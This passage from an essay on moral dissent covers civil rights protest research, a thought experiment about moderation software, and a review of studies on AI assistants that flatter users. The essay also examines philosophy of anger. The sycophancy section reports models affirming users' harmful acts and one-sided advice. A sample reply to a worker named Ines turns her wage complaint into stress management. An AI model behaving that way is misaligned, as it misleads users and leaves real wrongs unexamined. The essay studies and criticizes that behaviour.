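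In September 1962, Birmingham's merchants promised to take down humiliating racial signs in their stores, and in return local Black leaders stopped all demonstrations. A few signs came down briefly, but the rest stayed up. Organizers then planned protests for Easter, the biggest shopping season after Christmas, so that a boycott would cost the merchants money. They postponed the protests twice so that Eugene "Bull" Connor, the segregationist in charge of the police, could not use them in his campaign for mayor.

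King defends campaigns that create "constructive, nonviolent tension" so that a community that has refused to negotiate must face the issue. He adds that protesters merely expose tension that already exists, and he compares injustice to a boil that cannot heal while it is covered. He complains that white moderates prefer "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to a positive peace in which people have justice, and says he has almost concluded that these moderates are a greater obstacle to Black freedom than the Ku Klux Klan.

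His distinction is a reason not to judge the health of a discussion by how calm it is. Complaints can stop because people have solved the problem or because they have given up, and a count of angry messages is low in both cases.

Part of the campaign's force came from how the police behaved. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, cites histories showing that organizers chose Birmingham partly because they expected its police chief to lose his temper in front of reporters. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief deliberately held back, and when some in a crowd threw bricks and bottles, the *New York Times* put it on the front page. King called off further protests there and declared a day of penance. One reporter considered a peaceful picket line in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, a dull story, although nobody had ever picketed there before.

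### Disapproval of the protests

Most Americans who knew about the civil rights demonstrations disliked them. Roper Center's *iPOLL Search Results*, a compilation of polls from the 1960s, includes a 1961 Gallup survey about the Freedom Riders, who challenged segregation by riding buses through the South. Among people who had some idea who the riders were, 61% disapproved of them and 22% approved. In August 1963, 71% of adults had heard of the upcoming March on Washington, and of these, 60% viewed it unfavorably and 23% favorably. Gallup also asked whether mass demonstrations would help or hurt the cause of racial equality. In June 1963, 60% said they would hurt and 27% said they would help. By May 1964, 74% said they would hurt and 16% said they would help.

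To answer the last question, people had to predict what would work, and a supporter of civil rights could honestly have answered "hurt". That may explain why dislike of the protests coexisted with support for the law. In October 1964, 73% of Americans said that Black people should stop demonstrating now that they had made their point. In the same month, 58% approved of the new Civil Rights Act and 31% did not, according to PBS. If both figures are right, at least 31% approved of the law and wanted the demonstrations to stop. By April 1965, 76% favored the proposed voting rights law, according to the Pew Research Center (2020), though most people also wanted the government to enforce the 1964 act with moderation.

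Public attention to civil rights also grew. Wasow notes that about 5% of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem in December 1962, and 48% did so in mid-1963, after the Birmingham campaign. The figure then fell almost as quickly. A platform optimized for user satisfaction in 1963 would have had a strong incentive to show people less of the demonstrations while the protests were changing what the country talked about.

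### Measuring the effect of protest

Polls cannot show whether protests caused anyone to change sides. Wasow compared counties near Black-led protests with similar counties farther away in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as near if a sizable protest had taken place within 100 miles of it in the two years before an election. He used the Democratic vote share as a proxy for support for Black interests, because the Democrats had become the party of civil rights. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points, while protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

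Protests don't happen in random places, so Wasow used rainfall to check the second result. After an assassin killed King on April 4, 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, and rain kept people at home in some areas. Wasow used that week's rainfall to predict where violence occurred, and estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there was little protest to prevent, had no clear relation to the vote. In 10,000 simulations of the election without those protests, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon about 75% of the time.

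Wasow could not run the same check on nonviolent protest, because his data include only 18 such events in the four weeks after the assassination. The finding most relevant to King's argument therefore depends on the weaker of the two methods. Ryan Enos, another political scientist, warns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics in the 1960s differed too much from today's for easy comparison.

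Experiments allow tighter control over what people see, and their results are less favorable to disruption. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protests that people consider harmful, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. Participants (3,399 in total, according to the Spanish-language site Psyciencia) consistently gave less support to movements that used these tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also gave less support to the cause. The pattern held for animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion protests, largely regardless of what participants already believed.

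These results conflict with Wasow's less than they seem to. Participants in an experiment read one account of a protest and answer at once, whereas Americans in 1963 followed the story for months and saw how the police responded. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* reports that the researchers expect violent repression could still turn opinion toward protesters, even ones who use extreme tactics. Also, the experiments measure popularity, but the Birmingham boycott could pressure merchants without being popular.

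One group's unpopular tactics can help its more moderate allies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this with 2,772 people in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In their first experiment, on factory farming, participants read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held marches and teach-ins, others that it blocked the offices of meat producers and poured blood and entrails on delivery trucks. The group's stated aim also varied, from better farm conditions and eating less meat to a complete end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

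Radical tactics made the group that used them less popular, as expected, but raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25, because its methods looked tamer by comparison. The increase is about a seventh of a standard deviation, and a second experiment, on climate activism, found an effect of about the same size. The tactics did not change participants' willingness to eat less meat. Simpson and colleagues caution that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely, and that in real politics opponents would try to convince the public that the groups were the same.

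The finding about aims applies to the woman at the family dinner, who thinks that everyone who buys the pork shares the blame. Support for the first group averaged 4.46 when it wanted better farms and 2.53 when it wanted nobody to eat animals, a wider gap than its tactics produced. An uncompromising moral claim can therefore reduce support for its speaker even if she makes it peacefully. The demand that nobody eat animals did not make the moderate group less popular, and if anything people identified with that group slightly more.

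### A thought experiment: Birmingham with today's software

Suppose the Birmingham campaign had taken place online, with King's letter as a post and four kinds of software acting on it. Nobody can know what would have happened, but the letter's wording and the polls narrow the plausible outcomes.

A rephrasing tool would change little in the opening paragraphs of King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail," where he calls the clergymen "men of genuine good will" and promises a patient reply. Later he blames "the appalling silence of the good people" and compares white moderates to the Klan as obstacles to Black freedom. A politer version might say that some people who share the campaign's goals have been slow to support its methods, which is true but wouldn't make anyone feel accused. The slogan "Freedom Now!" would lose more of its meaning if softened, because it demands freedom immediately. The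 tool would barely change the clergymen's statement, because people who want things to stay as they are can usually ask for that in mild words.

A toxicity filter might block the letter altogether. King quotes the slur that white people used in place of Black men's names, and he describes lynchings, drownings and police officers who kick and kill, to show why people could not wait any longer. A filter that scores words with little regard to their purpose could classify his account of abuse as abusive. The same filter might also have protected the campaign. King writes that Birmingham had seen more unsolved bombings of Black homes and churches than any other American city, and people who live with bombings presumably also receive threats. Blocking the threats would have made it safer to speak.

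A system that ranks posts by how far opposing groups both approve of them would have treated the civil rights campaign's goals and methods differently. It would have ranked a call to march low, because Black and white Americans disagreed about protest. In October 1966, 85% of white Americans told the Harris poll that demonstrations hurt the advancement of Black rights more than they helped, while in May 1969, 70% of Black adults told Gallup that such protests had helped. A post saying that every citizen should be able to vote might have ranked high, since 76% of the country favored the voting rights law in 1965, and wider circulation for that claim would have been a real gain. Even news of a particular protest could have ranked high. After police attacked marchers in Selma, Alabama, 48% of Americans sided with the civil rights groups and 21% with the state, but there would have been no such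 news if people hadn't marched.

Finally, an AI mediator would have looked for a statement that King, the clergymen, the merchants and the city could all accept. It might have written that everyone deserves fair treatment and that local leaders should resolve grievances through negotiation, which the clergymen had more or less said already. If King had then objected that the merchants had broken their last agreement, a good mediator might have added a deadline for removing the signs. That would have been useful, and King did call negotiation the purpose of direct action. But nothing had forced the merchants to keep their earlier promise, and better drafting would not have changed that.

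Software that reduces friction could not have stopped the marches in Birmingham in 1963 or ended the Easter shopping boycott. A boycott puts pressure on people even if they have never read the argument for it, which is a reason to doubt that smoother language would have stopped the campaign. Marches depend more on words, partly because organizers have to recruit people. As Wasow observes, almost nobody sees a protest directly, so its wider effect depends on reports and pictures. In 1963 those reports went through newspaper editors and television producers, who liked conflict because it made good stories. If the software that now handles such reports favored calm, a march would still take place, but fewer people would learn the reasons for it.

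### Disruption by the other side

All three cases concern practices that nearly everyone now rejects, which is a serious weakness in the test. People remember the protesters who turned out to be right, so a history of famous protests will make disruption look wiser than it was. Defenders of slavery and segregation also used disruption. Southern members walked out of the House in December 1837 to hold what Jenkins and Stewart call a war council, and several southern communities offered $50,000 for the abolitionist Arthur Tappan, dead or alive. King's letter mentions "massive resistance", the segregationists' campaign against the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on schools. Segregationists could describe themselves as dissenters from a norm that the powerful had imposed on them, and many no doubt believed it.

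A fairer test would select campaigns regardless of whether anyone now admires them. Stephan and Chenoweth, whose 2008 study Wasow cites, compared campaigns across many countries and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. These rates indicate which methods tend to win, but an unjust campaign can win too. Wasow also suspects that his results fit egalitarian movements better than movements that defend a hierarchy, so the advantage he found for nonviolent protest may not extend to every cause.

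King distinguishes the two sides by their conduct. He asks anyone who breaks an unjust law to do so openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty, and he contrasts this with the segregationist who evades or defies the law. Like Anderson's idea of judging a moral change by the process that produced it, this rule can be applied before anyone agrees on who is right. It excludes the bombers and the men who put a price on Tappan's head, but not a sincere segregationist who sits down in a school doorway and goes quietly to jail. Software that allows King's kind of disruption will also allow that segregationist's, and other people will have to answer the segregationist's argument.

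## Assistants that agree with the user

People have to decide that something is wrong before they join a march or object at a family dinner, and many now talk such decisions over with a chatbot. Surveys that Cheng and colleagues cite suggest that nearly a third of American teenagers have serious conversations with AI instead of with people, and that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked it for relationship advice. An assistant that sides with its user can agree with a woman who objects to pig crates before any relative has heard her objection, and can also agree with her brother when he asks whether she is being unfair to farmers.

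### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers at first measured sycophancy mainly as agreement with checkable claims, such as a user's statement that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues study a broader form, social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, point of view or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting what the user wrote, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong."

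*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers, some of which cover several forms of sycophancy. Of these, 44 study models that openly give way on a checkable point, 30 study models that openly adopt a user's opinion or moral stance, and only 16 study subtler ways of favoring an opinion, such as leaving out the alternatives. Of the 106 experts also surveyed, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviors count. Most included slanting an answer toward the user's opinion, but they were divided over softened feedback. The definition used can reverse a result. For example, a benchmark of factual disputes ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while one based on personal conflicts ranks Gemini as the least.

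Slanted answers are probably the bigger problem for moral dissent. An assistant could help the woman prepare her case against crates without praise, and never mention how a pig farmer would reply.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, four proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven with open weights. They used another language model to judge the answers and, among those that took a clear position, counted how many affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models affirmed the user at a rate 48% higher than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models affirmed the user 47% of the time.

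The team also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster is zero. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, averages the advice requests and the Reddit posts, according to Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, because a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated.

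A forum's verdict is a reasonable standard for most of these posts, such as one from a person who left trash in a park, but a poor one for moral dissent, because a dissenter by definition holds a view that most people think is wrong. If the woman asked the forum whether she was wrong to tell her family that they share the blame for pig crates, a crowd of pork buyers might well say yes. An assistant that supported her would then count as sycophantic, and one that followed the crowd would advise her to apologize. The same standard would have gone against the Freedom Riders, who were unpopular in 1961. Developers who reduce sycophancy by matching majority opinion could therefore make assistants worse for dissenters.

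Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Reddit users with paid online raters, but those raters are a crowd too. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng accepted the main findings but raised questions about method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues replied that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had compared AI with strangers who have no stake in the quarrel, and they don't know whether close friends would answer more like the models or less like them.

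### The effects of one conversation

The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, but the participants did not know about that judgment. Some read a reply that affirmed the person's behavior, and others read one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

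On seven-point scales, people who got the affirming replies felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, change their behavior or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

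A warm, human-sounding reply and a flat, mechanical one that took the same side did not differ significantly in their effect on these judgments. People who believed an AI wrote the reply trusted it less than people who believed a human wrote it, but it influenced them just as much.

These experiments compare agreement with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from agreement making people surer and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves.

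Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), the commentary that *Science* published alongside the study. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she said that asking real people for advice can lead to friction: "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." She thinks people who get distorted feedback from a machine gradually lose their sense of how to deal with others.

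Perry's point is convincing in the case of someone who litters or lies to a partner. But friction with other people mostly teaches a person what those people will accept, and what they accept may be wrong. The woman's relatives could teach her to stop mentioning pigs by sighing every time she does. That would make dinners easier without making anyone's moral views better supported.

### Why people reward agreement

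Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people rate agreement highly. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. The researchers suggest that people like to think of themselves as good, and that affirmation lets them do so without having to change.

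People don't easily recognize agreement as flattery. Participants told the Stanford team that the affirming and the critical AI were equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom said outright that the user was right. When a user asked about pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years, a model answered, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers another possible reason, which is that we wonder what a flattering person wants, but software has no obvious motive.

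People's stated preferences differ from their choices. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want when discussing a personal problem, they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations). Yet among 391 others who talked to either an affirming or a neutral chatbot, those who talked to the affirming one got more of both. In the test of three unlabelled chatbots, most people chose to continue with the affirming one, but they were no more likely than the rest to say their choice had given the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot tended to say its advice was the most objective. A substantial minority therefore wants something other than agreement, but a developer who builds a single assistant for everyone has a reason to follow the majority.

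### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment as one of five studies with 3,075 people in total. Participants either had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot or used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where the user's own plan was questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm.

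Users of the affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives and almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The gap between these two preferences was 0.37 points narrower on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral chatbot. Users of the affirming chatbot also expressed stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused than the other chatbots' advice.

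Users of the affirming chatbot were no less intellectually humble than users of the neutral one (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations) and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. They were more certain of their views than users of the challenging chatbot, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. In the separate test where one affirming conversation did not increase blame, it also did not make people worse at seeing the other party's point of view.

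Together with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, these null results suggest that much of the harm comes from the absence of criticism. People reconsidered when they were told they were wrong, but praise left them roughly where a balanced conversation would have. Few users get a conversation that balanced, though. Ibrahim and colleagues had to add a second step to remove validation from their neutral chatbot's answers, because the underlying model already tended to favor the user.

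### Moral dilemmas

Ryu and colleagues studied moral choices directly, with only 31 participants, all Korean speakers with some experience of AI. Each considered three dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend who has confessed to a crime that an innocent person is suspected of. They discussed one dilemma with a chatbot that praised their choice and disparaged the alternative, another with a chatbot that avoided judgment and told them the decision was theirs, and the third with a chatbot that set out the advantages and disadvantages of each option and asked whether they had considered both.

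Participants switched sides in only three of the 93 chatbot sessions (3.2%). Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 9.0 points after praise, 8.4 after the noncommittal replies and 4.7 after the balanced ones. They scored higher on questions about open-mindedness after the balanced conversation. For example, they averaged 5.18 out of 7 on the dogmatism items, where a higher score means less dogmatic, compared with 4.09 after praise and 4.29 after the noncommittal replies.

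These numbers are imprecise because so few people took part. Participants were also reporting how open-minded they had been in a conversation they had just finished, and a person who has spent ten minutes answering objections will naturally report having considered some. The participants worked through invented cases in one sitting, so the study doesn't show whether anyone became more open-minded in general.

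The interviews are more informative. After the chatbot praised them, one participant said, "I felt there was no need to talk anymore." Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that people felt they had talked enough after affirming conversations. Most participants thought the noncommittal chatbot was insincere, but some took its silence for approval. The balanced chatbot made people uncomfortable at first, but several later said their position was more developed. Participants who had already decided tended to want praise, while those still unsure preferred to have their reasoning questioned.

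When people disagree about an accepted practice, a chatbot that never judges leaves things as they are. "Whatever you choose is valid" sounds fair to both siblings, but it suits the brother better because he only has to go on buying pork, while his sister has to speak up, change what she eats and annoy her relatives.

### Measurements of newer models

Ryu, Ibrahim and their colleagues all used GPT-4o, now an old model, and instructed it to be agreeable or not. Their findings are therefore about a way of replying that newer models may or may not use by default.

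In November 2026, Klem and Peters, in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared how ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash respond in their consumer apps and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. The apps were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme comparison, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high in the app. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 earlier studies had relied mainly on APIs, so published figures may understate the sycophancy that app users encounter.

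They also gave each model 1,000 conflicts from both sides and counted how often it cleared both parties. In one example, a 15-year-old was angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asked whether she was wrong to go. A model cleared them both. DeepSeek's model did this in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface and 43% in the app, the reverse of the usual pattern. Klem and Peters asked the models for verdicts without explanations, and a human who heard only one side might make the same mistake. Still, if the woman and her brother both consulted such an assistant, each could arrive at dinner having been told they did nothing wrong.

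Anthropic examined requests for personal guidance from a sample of a million conversations with its assistant Claude in March and April 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Using an automatic classifier that assessed traits such as willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit, it found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The 9% is not comparable to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found in cases where the user was at fault, because Anthropic was grading its own product and most users in ordinary conversations have not done anything wrong. Anthropic also reports that its later model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

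Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague reran tests for 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reports for the Russian-language site TechInsider. Nearly half of the quirks had almost disappeared from the newest models, but three had become stronger, including the tendency to agree with users. Some of this measured agreement may be harmless. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) shows that common measures of social sycophancy also rise when an answer becomes more receptive without changing its conclusion. However, Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to worsen the longer people use a model, and most tests consist of a single question.

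### Dissenters and defenders both lose challenge

An assistant that agrees with everyone strengthens a dissenter's conviction as readily as it reassures someone who defends the accepted practice. After an evening with it, the woman may be surer that her relatives share the blame and her brother surer that she is a scold, so their argument could be louder. Each has also lost the chance to hear a serious objection beforehand and think about it in private. By the account of learning in Peirce and Medina, this is a loss because people who have never had to consider the other side get little from conflict except each other's anger.

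The kind of agreement affects how much a person's views harden. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and others that separated warm validation from one-sided facts. Validation mostly made people enjoy the chat and like the chatbot, while one-sided facts mostly made their attitudes more extreme. An assistant that calls the woman brave may therefore change her opinions less than one that lists only the ten worst findings about crates.

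Some models may also be easier to sway in one direction. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) gave three sizes of GPT-5.4 ambiguous moral scenarios along with a user's rating. The models shifted toward the user most consistently when the user condemned the behavior, while strong approval had little effect or even pushed the ratings the other way. Which sibling this favors probably depends on the question. The woman condemns a practice her brother finds acceptable, but if he asks whether she was wrong to insult their aunt over the roast, he is the one condemning.

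Defenders of a practice probably lose more than dissenters do when an assistant stops challenging them. The woman can hardly avoid the case for pork, which she encounters daily among her relatives, in the shops and with most of her friends. Her brother may meet nobody who thinks he is doing wrong. A frank assistant could be the only critic he ever consults voluntarily, and he loses that critic if the assistant is agreeable. Agreement may even help a dissenter who is alone and unsure, since people need some confidence to say an unpopular thing. The extra nine points of confidence in the study by Ryu and colleagues might lead a hesitant cousin to speak, or might let the cousin feel that the matter is settled.

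### From private advice to public learning

Nobody has yet followed a moral claim from a private chat to its effect on other people, and several of the steps in between are guesses. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues concern quarrels and personal habits, and Ryu and colleagues also used private dilemmas. In such cases the user usually accepts the norm and wants to know whether they broke it, whereas a moral dissenter rejects the norm itself. Rathje's experiment comes closer because it concerned political views, but people on either side of a moral dispute can hold more extreme attitudes.

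It is also unclear whether people who discuss a matter with an agreeable assistant then raise it with anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues asked what people expected of the next conversation but did not observe whether it happened. Users of the affirming chatbot spent no less time with others, though they may have talked about other things. Cheng and colleagues collected messages to the other party, but only as part of the experiment. A researcher could check fairly easily by asking people a week later whether they had raised the matter, and with whom.

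The effect on listeners is harder to study, and moral learning depends on it. An experimenter could recruit pairs of people who disagree about something like pig crates, let both consult an agreeable or a challenging assistant, and then have each pair talk. Afterwards, each person could try to state their partner's reasons, and the partner could say whether the account was right. This would measure understanding without requiring the experimenter to decide who is right.

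The long-term effect on a society could be good or bad. An assistant that helps a discouraged dissenter persist could help a society the way stubborn members help Zollman's groups. But an assistant that makes all its users surer of themselves, and leaves them feeling they have talked enough, would push a society toward the mix of stubbornness and sparse communication in which those groups never agreed.

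## Emotional support and moral anger

An assistant can side with a user and still fail to address the user's complaint. People who write to a chatbot about mistreatment usually describe what somebody did and show how they feel about it. The assistant can't check the account, but the feeling is clear from the message, so a reply that names the feeling and offers to ease it seems kind and safe. Raters who like supportive answers presumably like these replies too. After two or three of them, the conversation is about the user's stress, and the assistant has neither denied the wrong nor looked into it. A test that counts how often a model approves of what users did could miss this completely, because the replies need not approve of anything.

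Developers also have good reason to calm angry users. OpenAI listed fueling anger among the faults of the GPT-4o update it withdrew. But a model that learned only to avoid fueling anger would respond the same way to a worker whose employer had cheated her and to a man who wanted to slash his neighbor's tires.

### One complaint, two replies

Suppose a woman named Ines works in a hotel kitchen. The staff have always clocked out at ten and then cleaned for 20 minutes without pay, and most of them regard this as part of the job. After Ines asked the manager to pay for the time, the next schedule cut her from five shifts a week to three. At one in the morning she writes to a chatbot that the hotel is stealing from all of them, that the manager is punishing her for objecting, and that she is too angry to sleep.

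In the first version, the assistant tells Ines that feeling so undervalued sounds exhausting and that her anger makes sense. It suggests slow breathing and writing her feelings down to help her sleep, and a calm talk with the manager once she has rested. When Ines says that her colleagues are losing money too, the assistant praises her for caring about them and reminds her that she can only control her own response.

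A considerate friend might say any of this, but the assistant has turned "they don't pay us" into "you feel undervalued", and Ines could stop feeling undervalued without the hotel changing anything. Her colleagues were half of her complaint, but the assistant mentions them only as proof of her good character.

In the second version, the assistant says in one line that anyone might lie awake over this, then asks whether the manager requires the cleaning. Ines says yes. The assistant calculates that 20 minutes on five shifts a week comes to 80 hours over 48 weeks. It explains that employers in many places must pay for work they require, and suggests that she start recording the times. It is less sure why her shifts were cut. If everyone lost hours that week, a quiet season would explain the cut better than revenge, so it advises her to compare schedules with her colleagues before she accuses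 anyone. It also warns her that she could lose more work if she confronts the manager again.

The second reply may not help Ines sleep, but it separates a complaint that looks sound from one she has yet to establish, and it directs her to talk to the people who have the same grounds for the first. Most of them accept the unpaid cleaning, so telling them it is theft would be dissent, much like that of the woman who objects to pig crates at dinner.

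### When anger fits

In *The Aptness of Anger*, Amia Srinivasan (2018) points out that a person who asks why someone is angry may want a cause or a justification. A bigot who calls an angry woman shrill gives a cause for her anger and avoids the question of whether it is justified. Srinivasan thinks well-meaning people do something similar when they tell an angry person that anger will backfire. She imagines an unfaithful lover who tells you not to get angry because it will only lead to more cheating. This might be true, and it gives you another reason to be angry. The first reply to Ines is much kinder, but it too addresses the causes and effects of her anger and not her reasons for it.

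Anger is apt when it is a fitting response to a real wrong, whether or not it is useful. Srinivasan gives several conditions for aptness but not a complete definition. Someone must have committed a moral violation, whereas a person can be disappointed merely because things did not go as they wished. The angry person must know about the violation and be angry because of it, which excludes someone who knows you lied but gets angry at everything you do. The anger must also be proportionate, so lifelong fury over a white lie about a meal is not apt.

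A sleepless night over 80 hours' wages seems proportionate, and Ines knows about the unpaid work because she does it. Whether her anger about the shifts is apt depends on why the manager cut them, which only the second reply helps her find out. If the manager cut them just because the hotel was quiet, but Ines had good grounds to suspect revenge, Srinivasan would call her anger excused but inapt.

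Srinivasan argues that apt anger has value even when it changes nothing, and she compares it to appreciating beauty. She imagines someone who holds all the correct moral beliefs and performs every duty, yet feels nothing about injustice. She thinks this person has done no wrong but lacks something, as does someone who knows that a painting is beautiful but never feels it. A skeptic can insist that only actions matter. Srinivasan replies that the same skepticism would count against the value of truth and knowledge. The reply is reasonable, but it will not persuade anyone who finds the painting a poor comparison. Her other argument is easier to accept. By getting angry, people mark a wrong in public and call on others to recognize it. If Ines's anger fades in a private chat, perhaps leaving her with the feeling of having talked enough that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, her coworkers never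 hear that call.

In *The Uses of Anger*, a speech on racism to the National Women's Studies Association, the poet Audre Lorde (1981) calls anger "loaded with information and energy." She recalls a white woman who told her at a conference, "Tell me how you feel but don't say it too harshly." Lorde wondered whether the woman objected to her manner or to having to change her life. A person can invite someone to share feelings and still refuse to hear the complaint. Another member wrote that Lorde seemed to speak with the moral authority of suffering, and Lorde answered that what people heard in her voice was "fury, not suffering." The first reply to Ines treats her fury as suffering, which an assistant can comfort without considering what the hotel did.

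Lorde defends anger, which seeks change, but not hatred, which seeks destruction, and she thinks answering anger with anger wastes energy. She also describes white women who hear a racist remark, stay silent out of fear, and later turn their fury on the first woman of color who talks about racism. If this is common, people who calm down without dealing with the cause may only postpone their anger and later aim it at the wrong person.

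In *The Case for Rage*, a philosophical defense of anger at racism, Myisha Cherry calls the useful kind Lordean rage. People who feel it want to change racist beliefs and policies and seek justice for everyone. Silva's *Review of Myisha Cherry's 'The Case for Rage'* describes the four kinds that Cherry rejects. People with rogue rage blame almost everybody. People with wipe rage blame scapegoats, as when unemployed white Americans think Mexicans are taking their jobs. Those with ressentiment rage want revenge on a dominant group whose power they envy, and those with narcissistic rage want justice only for themselves. Silva finds it plausible that Lordean rage has value beyond racial injustice. The distinction also applies in the kitchen, where Ines might want everyone paid or only her own shifts back.

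Cherry also criticizes popular anger management techniques for mostly teaching people to suppress or eliminate anger. Silva reports that Cherry advises angry people to express their anger, find allies who can help them judge whether it is right, and break a large cause into short-term goals. An assistant could help with the goals, but it is a poor substitute for allies, who might see the same schedule and remember last winter's.

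Silva thinks that Cherry's tests may be too easy to pass. If racism is everywhere, angry people can always find evidence of it and may judge all their rage to be justified. They can also become more convinced that they are right when their anger meets resistance. Cherry does set limits, saying in an interview with Ober (2021), *Anger as an appropriate power source for social justice*, that Lordean rage becomes morally inappropriate when it responds to an isolated incident or targets scapegoats. But the angry person still has to apply those limits, and an assistant that agrees with everything would make that harder.

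### The case against anger

Martha Nussbaum condemns anger even when it responds to injustice. According to Thomason's review of her 2016 book, *Anger and Forgiveness*, Nussbaum thinks angry people take one of two roads. On the road of payback, they imagine that hurting the offender will make up for their own injury, which Nussbaum calls "magical thinking." On the road of status, they see the injury as a loss of rank and want to regain it by dominating others. She makes an exception for a rare state called Transition-Anger, in which a person recognizes an outrage and immediately turns to preventing another.

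Srinivasan replies that angry people often want recognition. If a friend betrays you, you may want the friend to feel the pain that the betrayal caused you, but seeing the friend break a leg would not satisfy you. Similarly, Ines might want the manager to admit that the staff earned the money. The philosophers disagree about how common the desire for revenge is, but the first reply to Ines fits neither view. Transition-Anger still includes outrage, so an assistant that followed Nussbaum would steer Ines away from picturing the manager's humiliation and toward the wages.

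Glen Pettigrove (2012), in *Meekness and 'Moral' Anger*, defends the virtue of meekness, by which he means a disposition to respond calmly and kindly to aggravating treatment. He does not recommend giving in. He considers people who stay calm out of fear of punishment servile, and he does not consider those who stay calm out of despair meek either. If Ines settles down because she has concluded that nothing will change, Pettigrove would not count that as a success.

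He also worries that anger distorts judgment. In a passage that Srinivasan quotes, he says studies suggest that a person angry about something at work is more likely to come home and kick the cat, and to believe that the cat deserves it. Ines's justified anger about the cleaning could likewise make her too sure that the manager cut her shifts out of spite.

Maxime Lepoutre's *The Red Mist* (2023) also reviews experiments showing that anger makes people less alert to risk. Angry people judge a bad outcome to be less likely, or less bad, than they otherwise would. Lepoutre thinks that this blindness sometimes protects self-respect. He cites the writer Soraya Chemaly, who at 14 punched a man in the windpipe when he grabbed her arm. She usually froze in similar situations while she worked out the danger. Fear of retaliation keeps many people from resisting and also conveys to them that they have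 no right to object. Lepoutre accepts that the danger can outweigh this protection. An adviser who is not angry can point out the risk, as the second reply does when it warns Ines that she could lose more work.

### Affective injustice

In 1965, the writer James Baldwin debated the conservative editor William F. Buckley on whether America had achieved its dream at the expense of its Black citizens. Buckley agreed that discrimination was terrible, asked what Black Americans proposed to do about it, and warned that a confrontation would bring white violence. Srinivasan calls this kind of argument the counterproductivity critique. She grants for the sake of argument that anger usually makes things worse for the people who feel it, and asks why that should settle whether they ought to be angry.

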